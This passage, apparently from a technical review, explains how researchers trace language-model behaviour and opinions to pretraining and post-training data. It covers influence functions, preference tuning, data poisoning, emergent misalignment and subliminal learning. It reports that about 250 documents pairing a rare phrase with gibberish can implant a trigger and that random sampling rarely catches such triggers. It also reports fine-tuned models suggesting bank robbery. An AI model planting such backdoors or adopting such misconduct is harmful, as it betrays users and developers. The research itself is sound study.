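Here ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) are the two gradients. H, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly the gradients change as the parameters change, averaged over the training data. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the approximate increase in the loss on q from retraining the model without z. A high score therefore means that the answer would become less likely without the document.

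Suppose a model has only two parameters, the answer's gradient is (2, 1), and H has the value 4 for the first parameter, 1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. Without H, documents with gradients (1, 2) and (2, 0) have the same score:

2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4

With H, each product is divided by the value for its parameter, and the scores differ:

2/4 + 2/1 = 2.5 and 4/4 + 0/1 = 1

The first parameter gets less weight because the loss rises steeply when it changes, so the rest of the training data keeps it near its original value when one document is removed.

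For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes training reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. It estimates the effect of removing one document at a time. If fifty websites carry the same report about a dam, removing one may change almost nothing, so all fifty can have low scores even though removing them all would change the answer.

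The most direct check is to compare the scores with the results of actual retraining. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed 50 training examples, one at a time, from the data for a small GPT-2 model. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.36 for an existing method, LoGRA, and about 0.03 higher for the paper's new method. The scores therefore give some indication of what removing a document would do, but they rank individual documents poorly.

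Influence estimates also seem unreliable for larger groups of data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) reports small preliminary experiments in which influence scores for whole data sources had a negative rank correlation with the sources' measured value in several subject areas. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites three studies, from 2022 to 2026, in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models.

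A less demanding test is whether the highest-scoring documents are relevant at all. Sindlinger and colleagues used their retrained models to find facts and grammatical patterns that a model had learned from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed. Up to 86% were for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 35% were for facts. With one method on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris but not France.

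Sindlinger and colleagues compared these methods with BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. BM25 found the relevant sentences every time for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", while influence methods reached only 30%. But it did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two other grammatical patterns. The result for facts is partly due to the test, which compared scores for a right and a wrong answer. BM25 improved substantially when the team ranked sentences for the right answer alone.

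Influence methods have particular trouble when many documents repeat the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained models on invented facts so that they knew which documents contained each one. When each fact appeared in a single document, the influence method TRAK found about 90% of the correct documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%. The share found by EK-FAC, which approximates H more closely, fell from 70% to 45%. Text search did well in both cases, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

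Yu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the usual measure of loss. Its gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When a model predicts a token with 99% confidence, this factor shrinks the token's gradient to a hundredth of its size, so the words that state a well-learned fact barely affect the score. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

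Even with such improvements, influence scores, like text search, are best used to choose which documents to remove. Retraining without them then tests whether the choice was right.

### From small experiments to large assistants

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than commercial assistants. Tice and colleagues trained their models on about a tenth as much text as the larger OLMo 3 model, and did not use reinforcement learning in post-training. *Hubble* found that inserted text leaves a weaker trace when it makes up a smaller part of the training set, so an effect measured with 500 billion tokens may shrink with 5 trillion.

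Synthetic documents probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary web text as well. Tice and colleagues used thousands of documents for every matched question, each describing what an AI system did in a specific situation and why. When they used fiction with well-behaved AI characters, the effect was much weaker. They suggest that most of the words in a story are about other things, and that the main documents may have worked so well because they resembled the test questions.

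Multiple-choice tests can also show improvements that do not appear in conversation. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict from a fine-tuning dataset whether training on it would make a model more deceptive, more flattering or otherwise worse. Given a random case where the behaviour increased and another where it did not, their best system gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data did so 48% to 65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

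Chen and colleagues then used the signals from their system to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Models trained on the remaining data usually did better on multiple-choice questions but were little better in open-ended conversations.

A model can also state a belief without acting on it. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model that exploiting flaws in its training tasks was compatible with good behaviour. The model maintained this belief even in debate. The researchers had hoped this belief would stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it learned to exploit such flaws, but it did not.

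Some evidence suggests that added documents affect more capable assistants. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models could end up with different values. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up Tice and colleagues' experiment. In most settings, documents about misaligned AI brought the same improvements as documents about aligned AI, and neither kind brought broad improvements on tests of scheming. If both viewpoints help equally, much of the benefit probably comes from their shared topic. Training on neutral documents about the same situations could test this.

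## How post-training alters what pretraining instilled

A count of web text describes only the starting point for post-training. Tice and colleagues found that post-training can even reverse which of two models shows a behaviour more often. The outcome depends on the training method as well as the data.

### What each method does to an existing tendency

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, so it also pulls the model towards the proportions in the fine-tuning data. If 60% of the example answers to a question call a dam safe, training pushes the model towards a 60% probability of answering "safe", whatever probability it gave that answer before.

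Preference tuning and reinforcement learning reward some answers over others, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the model that best balances the reward against the penalty:

new probability = starting probability × e^(s × reward) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and s is the training pressure, which rises as the penalty weakens. Because the formula multiplies the starting probability, the starting model still influences the result.

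Suppose the rewards come from people's choices between pairs of answers, and a fraction q of the choices favour "safe" over "unsafe". Under the standard model of such choices, the formula becomes:

new odds of "safe" = starting odds × (q / (1 − q))^s

The table shows the resulting probability of "safe" for s = 10, a common setting.

| Starting probability | Fine-tuning, 50% "safe" | Preference tuning, 50% "safe" | Fine-tuning, 60% "safe" | Preference tuning, 60% "safe" |
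|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 60% | 87% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 60% | 37% |

Fine-tuning on balanced data moves every model to 50%, while preference tuning on balanced data changes nothing. When 60% of the data favours one answer, preference tuning moves a model that starts at 50% to almost 100% for that answer, but a model that starts at 1% reaches only 37%. These figures assume unlimited training on one question, and real training stops earlier.

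Reinforcement learning is further limited because it can reward only answers that the model produces. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, draws several answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If a model outputs "safe" 5% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of containing no "safe" answer to reward.

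### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared these methods on data in which they controlled the balance of opinion. They used Pew Research Center survey questions on which the majority answer differed between two groups of Americans: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, or evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They trained on 25 rewordings of each question in one half of the set and tested on the other half.

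For each pair of groups, they built eleven datasets in which the share of examples following the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, along five paths that all began with supervised fine-tuning. One path stopped there, and the others added direct preference optimisation (DPO, a common form of preference tuning), GRPO, or both in either order. Every stage before the last used balanced data.

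The team scored each model with two formulas, where p is the first group's share of the examples:

agreement = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group

amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, or p − agreement if p is below 0.5

Suppose 70% of the examples follow the Democratic answer. If 88 of a model's 100 answers match the Democratic majority, 10 match the Republican one and 2 match neither, agreement is 88/98, or 0.90. Amplification is 0.90 − 0.70, or 20 percentage points.

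The next table averages, in percentage points, Liu and colleagues' nine results for each path (three models, each with three pairs of groups). The results cover the eight unequal mixtures between 10% and 90%. A model that always gave the more common answer would score 25, one that matched the mixture would score 0, and one that always split its answers evenly would score −25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
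|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, every path exaggerated the imbalance on average, and 44 of the 45 individual results showed exaggeration. On the other questions, the models leaned towards the more common opinion, but usually by less than the data did. That lean changed mainly when the mixture was between 30% and 70%, and levelled off outside that range.

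Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which uses only each model's most likely answer and so counts a 70–30 split as 100–0. Scoring with the full probabilities reduced amplification for all five paths, most of all for fine-tuning alone, but did not eliminate it. A chatbot that samples words according to their probabilities would probably amplify less than the table suggests.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their rate of agreement with an opinion closely matched that opinion's share of the data. Reasoning therefore reduced the exaggeration, but the models still learned to favour whichever opinion was more common.

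### Whether balanced data removes a preference

Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could undo a preference. They fine-tuned Llama on the eleven party mixtures, which gave models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then used each mixture for a final stage of training.

A second round of fine-tuning made every model agree equally with the two parties at some mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, as the preference-tuning formula predicts. The most partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement.

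Four of the eleven Llama models trained with DPO followed by GRPO did not reach equal agreement with any final mixture, and the same was true of eight of eleven in a repeat with OLMo. This path exaggerated its own data least but preserved earlier preferences most. The comparison is slightly uneven because the three-stage paths used the old mixture for two stages and the two-stage paths used it for one.

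An earlier preference can also leave traces that a model's answers do not show. After training, the team halved the change that the last stage had made to the models' parameters. In two-stage models whose last stage had reversed an earlier party preference, about half the answers that matched the new party switched to the old one (59% in one direction and 48% in the other). Where both stages had favoured the same party, at most 1% switched.

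### How much survives unrelated fine-tuning

Most post-training data is unrelated to any particular opinion in the web corpus. Graf and colleagues tested how such data affects a preference learned in pretraining. They trained models of five sizes on OLMo 3's web text, adding a small proportion of passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no such passages.

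On new questions, the team measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company. The table shows the percentage-point increase over a model trained without the passages, when the passages made up 0.1% of pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
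| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The passages had about the same effect on all the base models, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. After fine-tuning, the effect also depended much less on how large a share of the tokens the passages made up. In the largest model, raising that share from 0.001% to 0.1% increased the effect from 11.2 to 19.0 points before fine-tuning, but only from 2.3 to 2.6 afterwards.

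The small numbers after fine-tuning are uncertain because they come from 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies. The exposure was also extreme. When the 40 passages, each about 50 tokens long, made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model trained on each one more than 20,000 times.

### When stances form

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models saved throughout post-training. It asked them 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

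Models' stances changed most during supervised fine-tuning, often very early. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, made it 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral. These shifts matched the stances in the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

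Preference tuning on two popular datasets generally changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although two of the three methods they tried raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. They attribute the small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. Training a Llama model to prefer the supportive answers raised its support on immigration by 53 points with DPO and 15 points with a related method, SimPO. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, had no effect. They attribute this to PPO's penalty for diverging from the starting model, and a smaller penalty allowed larger changes.

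For preference data, a researcher should measure how preferred answers differ from rejected ones. If 80% of the answers in each group call a dam unsafe, the data contains many statements about danger, but training on it does little to make the model produce more of them.

### Views that become hard to elicit

Post-training can also make a model less able to express a view that a user asks for. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always rewarding the same side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics left out of the training data.

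As training continued, the models also got worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the opposite side. In most failures, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, so refusal explains only a small share of them. Further training on identifying the views restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the model's default choice.

Commercial post-training combines many goals, so it may have a weaker effect than this deliberately one-sided training. But the experiment shows that if an assistant doesn't express a view, even when asked to, that is poor evidence that the view was rare in the pretraining corpus.

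### Pretraining or post-training as the source

Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or post-training contributes more to a model's opinions. The main evidence for pretraining comes from giving different base models the same post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo and T5 on each of two instruction datasets, then measured 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

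They grouped the resulting models by base model and, separately, by dataset, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. The score is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.104 for base models and 0.028 for datasets, so the base model mattered more, although both groupings were loose. Llama 2 and Mistral models showed the same pattern. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so their training text may not explain the whole difference.

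Pretraining can also influence reward models, the retrained language models that developers use to score answers during reinforcement learning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) describes two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences. When they scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest.

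Christian and colleagues found a similar difference between the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma. When they trained their own reward models on 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Training on about 100,000 or more preferences from another dataset largely removed it, but a gap remained between Qwen and both Llama and Gemma. Without access to the companies' corpora, nobody can tell which text caused these differences.

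Ceron and colleagues also favour pretraining as the source of OLMo 3's leaning on policy issues, because the base model already leaned the same way as the later versions. But all of OLMo 3's training sets lean that way. Stances are significantly stronger in the example conversations than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and in the preference pairs on three. The final assistant's leaning could therefore come from pretraining or post-training.

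Evidence that later training stages shape behaviour comes from experiments that start from one base model and vary the training that follows. Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning caused large changes, and Liu and colleagues could use it to produce almost any party preference. Graf and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on unrelated text removed most of a preference learned in pretraining in their larger models.

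Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. They behaved much like the finished products on tests of safety and cheating, so reinforcement learning seems to add little to these behaviours in Gemini. The team credits pretraining and fine-tuning together, so the result does not show how much each contributes, and the team does not extend it to other model families.

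Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments vary different things. An experiment with one base model cannot measure how much the choice of base model matters, and Bhatia and colleagues explicitly set pretraining aside. The relative influence of pretraining and fine-tuning probably also depends on the subject. Fine-tuning data may contain many examples of how to discuss immigration but none about a particular dam. In that case, what the assistant knows about the dam more likely comes from pretraining, though fine-tuning may still determine whether it gives a firm opinion.

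### Measuring each stage separately

A researcher with access to the saved versions of a model and its data can trace a behaviour in four steps:

1. Measure the base model, preferably by having it continue documents. Before training, Liu and colleagues' base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of multiple-choice questions, so those answers revealed nothing about opinions.
2. Put the same questions to the version saved after each later stage, with the same settings. Include document continuation at every stage, so that a change of test does not look like a change in the model.
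3. Count the relevant content of each stage's data separately. For fine-tuning, count the example answers. For preference tuning, compare preferred with rejected answers. For reinforcement learning, check which answers the reward favours.
4. Compare each change in behaviour with the data from the stage where it happened.

The hypothetical results below show why the intermediate versions matter.

| Stage | Relevant data | Model's answers calling the dam unsafe |
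|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 62% of pages about the dam call it unsafe | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Most examples about disputed risks are neutral | 35% |
| Preference tuning | Preferred answers warn of danger more often than rejected ones | 61% |

Fine-tuning removed much of the assistant's learned tendency to call the dam unsafe, and preference tuning brought it back. The final figure of 61% almost matches the corpus, but this doesn't show that the assistant simply kept what it had learned from the web. With different preference data, the same corpus could have led to an assistant that rarely called the dam unsafe.

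These steps show where a behaviour changed, but the visible content of a stage's data may not explain why. According to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data often fails to remove the behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that a preference can spread through data that contains no opinions. They took models with opposite group preferences and fine-tuned small models on their answers to school mathematics problems and other standard tests. The small models' preferences moved apart in the same directions as those of the models that wrote the answers.

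## Behaviour learned from few or no matching documents

Models can learn a behaviour from very few documents, and sometimes from documents that never mention it. For example, a chatbot may call a dam unsafe even if a researcher searches every stage of its training data for that claim and finds only three pages, or none.

### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents it takes to implant a narrow behaviour. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data to which they had added a fixed number of documents in which an unusual phrase came before meaningless text. They then checked whether the phrase made each model write nonsense.

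The behaviour appeared in models of every size with 250 documents but not with 100. The larger models trained on more ordinary text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. This twentyfold difference in share had little effect on the result.

One likely reason is that the phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so all the evidence about what follows it comes from those 250 documents, however large the corpus is. When a subject is widely debated, the corpus already contains many other documents about it, and the same number of additions has less effect. If 10,000 pages discuss a famous dam and half of them call it unsafe, adding 250 pages that call it unsafe raises that share from 50% to 51%. If only ten pages discuss an obscure dam and half call it unsafe, the same addition raises the share from 50% to 98%. Souly and colleagues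 did not test opinions, but this arithmetic suggests comparing the number of documents that express an opinion with the number on the same subject, rather than with the size of the whole corpus.

An implanted behaviour can also fade. In a related experiment, an unusual phrase made a model switch from English to German, and further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the effect.

### Facts that no document states

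A model can also combine evidence from many documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five real cities under made-up names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each statement gave only the distance or direction between one of the five and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away.

A statement of City 50337's distance from one known city places it somewhere on a circle around that city. A second distance, from another known city, narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually identifies the right one, which is Paris.

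The team trained ten models on about 5,000 statements per place, then asked them to name the cities with none of the statements in the prompt. The models answered correctly 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five cities. A model that had not been trained on the statements essentially failed when given up to 200 of them in its prompt and not allowed to reason step by step, so the trained models probably combined the evidence during training.

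The ability was unreliable on harder tasks. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, so newer models may do better still. But in ordinary web text, the evidence is spread among far more irrelevant material than in these training sets.

One web page might give the highest water level a dam can safely hold, and another might record a higher level from last winter. A model trained on both pages could infer that the dam is unsafe, but a search of the training data for that claim would find neither page.

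### Beliefs that writers imply

People often reveal what they believe without stating it. Someone who lives below a dam they believe is unsafe may write about keeping a packed bag by the door and never mention the dam's condition.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether models learn beliefs from reactions that reflect them. They used six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 340 short reactions to the same set of everyday events, such as a late bus. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief.

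The team trained ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on each set of reactions separately. The models then answered a questionnaire that offered six replies to each question, one per belief. The main analysis covered kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as what the person would do next or why the event had happened. Before training, models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the belief behind their training text 31% to 41% of the time. Copying cannot explain this shift, because none of the 576 replies appeared word for word in the training text. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce the shift.

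The training also affected unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues looked at factual questions that both the models trained on "incapable" reactions and those trained on "capable" ones could answer correctly. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" models. The training text contained no factual questions, so nobody could have predicted this by counting how often the text expressed ignorance.

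These models were trained on the reactions of one consistent character. When the team replaced some reactions with ones based on a different belief, the shift became less specific to the original belief. Web text mixes the work of many writers, so its effect is probably weaker.

### Broad misconduct from narrow examples

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one task can make it behave badly on others. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 by training models to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to incorrect advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per field. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct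 answers to the same questions did not cause such behaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured emergent misalignment in four open models. They trained each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then collected 240 answers to open-ended questions on other subjects. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. When they trained the models on good advice from the same fields instead, at most one answer in 240 was misaligned. The effect also occurs in larger models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code worsened the behaviour of models from four families, including one with 397 billion parameters.

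Almost identical text can have different effects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misconduct that models learn from insecure code largely disappears if the training data presents the same code as material for a security course. Counting the insecure code would not distinguish the two datasets. In the same paper, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more fields made the misconduct worse.

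Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character the model already represents, the model learns the intent the examples imply, or the cause lies in the training process.

Fine-tuning on web pages about villains may do little to bring out the malicious character, even if pretraining supplies it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from OLMo 3's training data for those that most strongly activated the internal patterns linked to misconduct. Many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, fine-tuning on those produced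 a rate that reached 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherent. For the model with the 10.4% rate, questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0%, so the subject matter had some effect. But the team could not tell whether the rest came from the question-and-answer format or from the model-written wording.

The direction of a change can also be hard to predict. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to name favourite sports teams from coastal US states and another to name Southern teams, using about 100 examples each. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed in similar ways, with no clear lean to either side. Part of the change may be noise, because the models also became less coherent.

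### Traits carried by unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from text that has no apparent connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and ask the student about its favourite animal. In one of the paper's tests, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

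That effect almost disappeared when the researchers removed the standing instructions that had accompanied the training examples. They also found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo later observed it in a small model without LoRA (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

Cloud and colleagues' theory requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. Under certain conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs then moves it towards the teacher, even in ways the outputs do not show. In line with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction for three animals.

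Tang and colleagues found that a shared start matters greatly but is not necessary. They used versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed in their random starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The table shows how often the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
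|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

To test what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Counting the numbers would therefore detect part of the signal, but a reader could not tell from them which animal the preference was for.

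An ordinary web crawl mixes text from many people and models, so a faint pattern from one teacher model is unlikely to dominate it. The risk is probably greater when a developer trains a model on synthetic text from an earlier version of the same model.

### Text that a model cannot use

A model cannot always use what its corpus contains. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn that "B is A". For example, a model trained on "The dam's designer was Maria Novak" may name the designer when asked about the dam, but not the dam when asked about Maria Novak.

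The variety of wording also matters. In experiments from the same year, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. Models that had seen each biography in only one wording could reproduce the text but mostly could not answer questions about it. Training on several wordings of each biography enabled models to answer such questions.

The reversal curse has exceptions. Treutlein and colleagues trained models to predict the output of simple functions, such as adding 14, from the input. The models could then also compute the input from the output. The team suggests that the models had already learned to reverse arithmetic during pretraining, whereas the link between two unfamiliar names is arbitrary.

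Wu and colleagues' experiment gives more recent evidence that presentation matters. They trained models on the same sentences in four formats and measured, in percentage points, how far the models' answers shifted towards the belief behind those sentences.

| Format of the training sentences | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
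| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own written thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The worksheet had about 50 to 60% of the effect of the model's own replies. The models learned to predict all four formats about equally well, so poor learning does not explain the difference. Qwen learned the worksheet best, yet its answers shifted least with that format.

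A model may learn a fact better from ten different explanations than from a thousand copies of one sentence. A researcher counting the documents that state a fact should therefore also record how many distinct wordings they use, whether they say "A is B" or "B is A", and whether the fact appears as a statement, a quotation or an answer to a question.

### Which searches could find these influences

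The table compares searches that could find each kind of influence with searches that would probably miss it.

| Influence | Could find it | Would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A rare phrase that triggers a behaviour | An exact search, if the researcher knows the phrase | A random sample, or the behaviour's share of the corpus |
| A fact inferred from several documents | Searches for each piece of evidence | A search for the conclusion |
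| An implied belief | Readers or classifiers that judge what the writer seems to believe | Keywords and explicit statements |
| Bad examples of a narrow task | Checks for errors or harm within each field | A search for the broader misconduct |
| A trait hidden in numbers | Records of which model wrote the text | Reading the text |

Random sampling is particularly poor at finding rare triggers. If 250 documents containing a trigger were among the 9.7 billion web documents in OLMo 3's pool, a sample of 500,000 would have about a 1.3% chance of including even one. Searching for separate pieces of evidence requires the researcher to already suspect what they imply together.

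Gradient-based methods can connect texts that share no words or topic. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code by how closely each example's gradient matched those of harmful answers from models trained on the insecure code. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model, where chance is 50%. The method requires examples of the harmful answers, so it can help explain a known behaviour but cannot list every behaviour that a dataset might cause. At these error rates, it would also flag many harmless documents in a corpus where bad examples are rare.

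Reddy and colleagues then used the scores to remove a fifth of the 939,343 examples in a post-training dataset. When models were trained on the rest, the success rate of an attack designed to make them give harmful answers fell by up to 22%. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, which few people would look for when searching for unsafe text.

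Even a complete list of bad examples would not show how much each one affects the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the bad examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% produced 20%.

For traits hidden in unrelated data, examining the model may work better than searching the corpus. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified such traits from the changes fine-tuning made to a student model's parameters, without access to the training data.

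## Inference when the training data are secret

Only the developer can search the training data of most widely used assistants. Outside researchers have to rely on other corpora, the model's predictions, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and whatever the developer discloses.

### When a proxy corpus will do

A proxy corpus is a public corpus that stands in for a hidden one. It works best for quantities that vary little between corpora. Researchers can check how much a quantity varies by measuring it in several public corpora, and the table gives some results from studies that did this.

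| What they measured | How well public corpora agree | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which side most documents take on eight broad policy issues | The same side in all six training sets | Ceron and colleagues |
| How strongly they lean that way | Roughly twice as strongly in some corpora as in others on free markets | Ceron and colleagues |
| Number of documents supporting a trivia fact | Rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 | Kandpal and colleagues |
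| Number of copies of a sentence from a novel | Rank correlation of 0.15 | Nik Khah |
| Frequency of Markdown headings | Hundreds of times higher in the Pile than in Dolma | Mahapatra |

A proxy can therefore support the claim that most documents with a view on environmental protection favour more of it, or that a famous dam is better documented than an obscure one, but it cannot show how many copies of a newspaper's article a model trained on. For each of 747 sentences, Nik Khah divided the number of copies in OLMo 2's corpus by the number in the Pile. The ratio was about 27 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. Even with the best single conversion factor, an estimate of the OLMo 2 count from the Pile count would be wrong by a factor of more than five for about one sentence in five.

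Agreement between public corpora is also weaker evidence about a commercial corpus. Public corpora draw heavily on Common Crawl, whereas a company may add licensed news archives, conversations with its users and synthetic text. A web corpus also cannot substitute for the company's post-training data.

### Completion tests

A completion test gives a model the opening of a text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Suppose a model that had never trained on an article could predict each next token correctly 80% of the time. Its chance of getting 50 in a row would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. A long match is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the text, unless the text consists of stock phrases that any model could predict.

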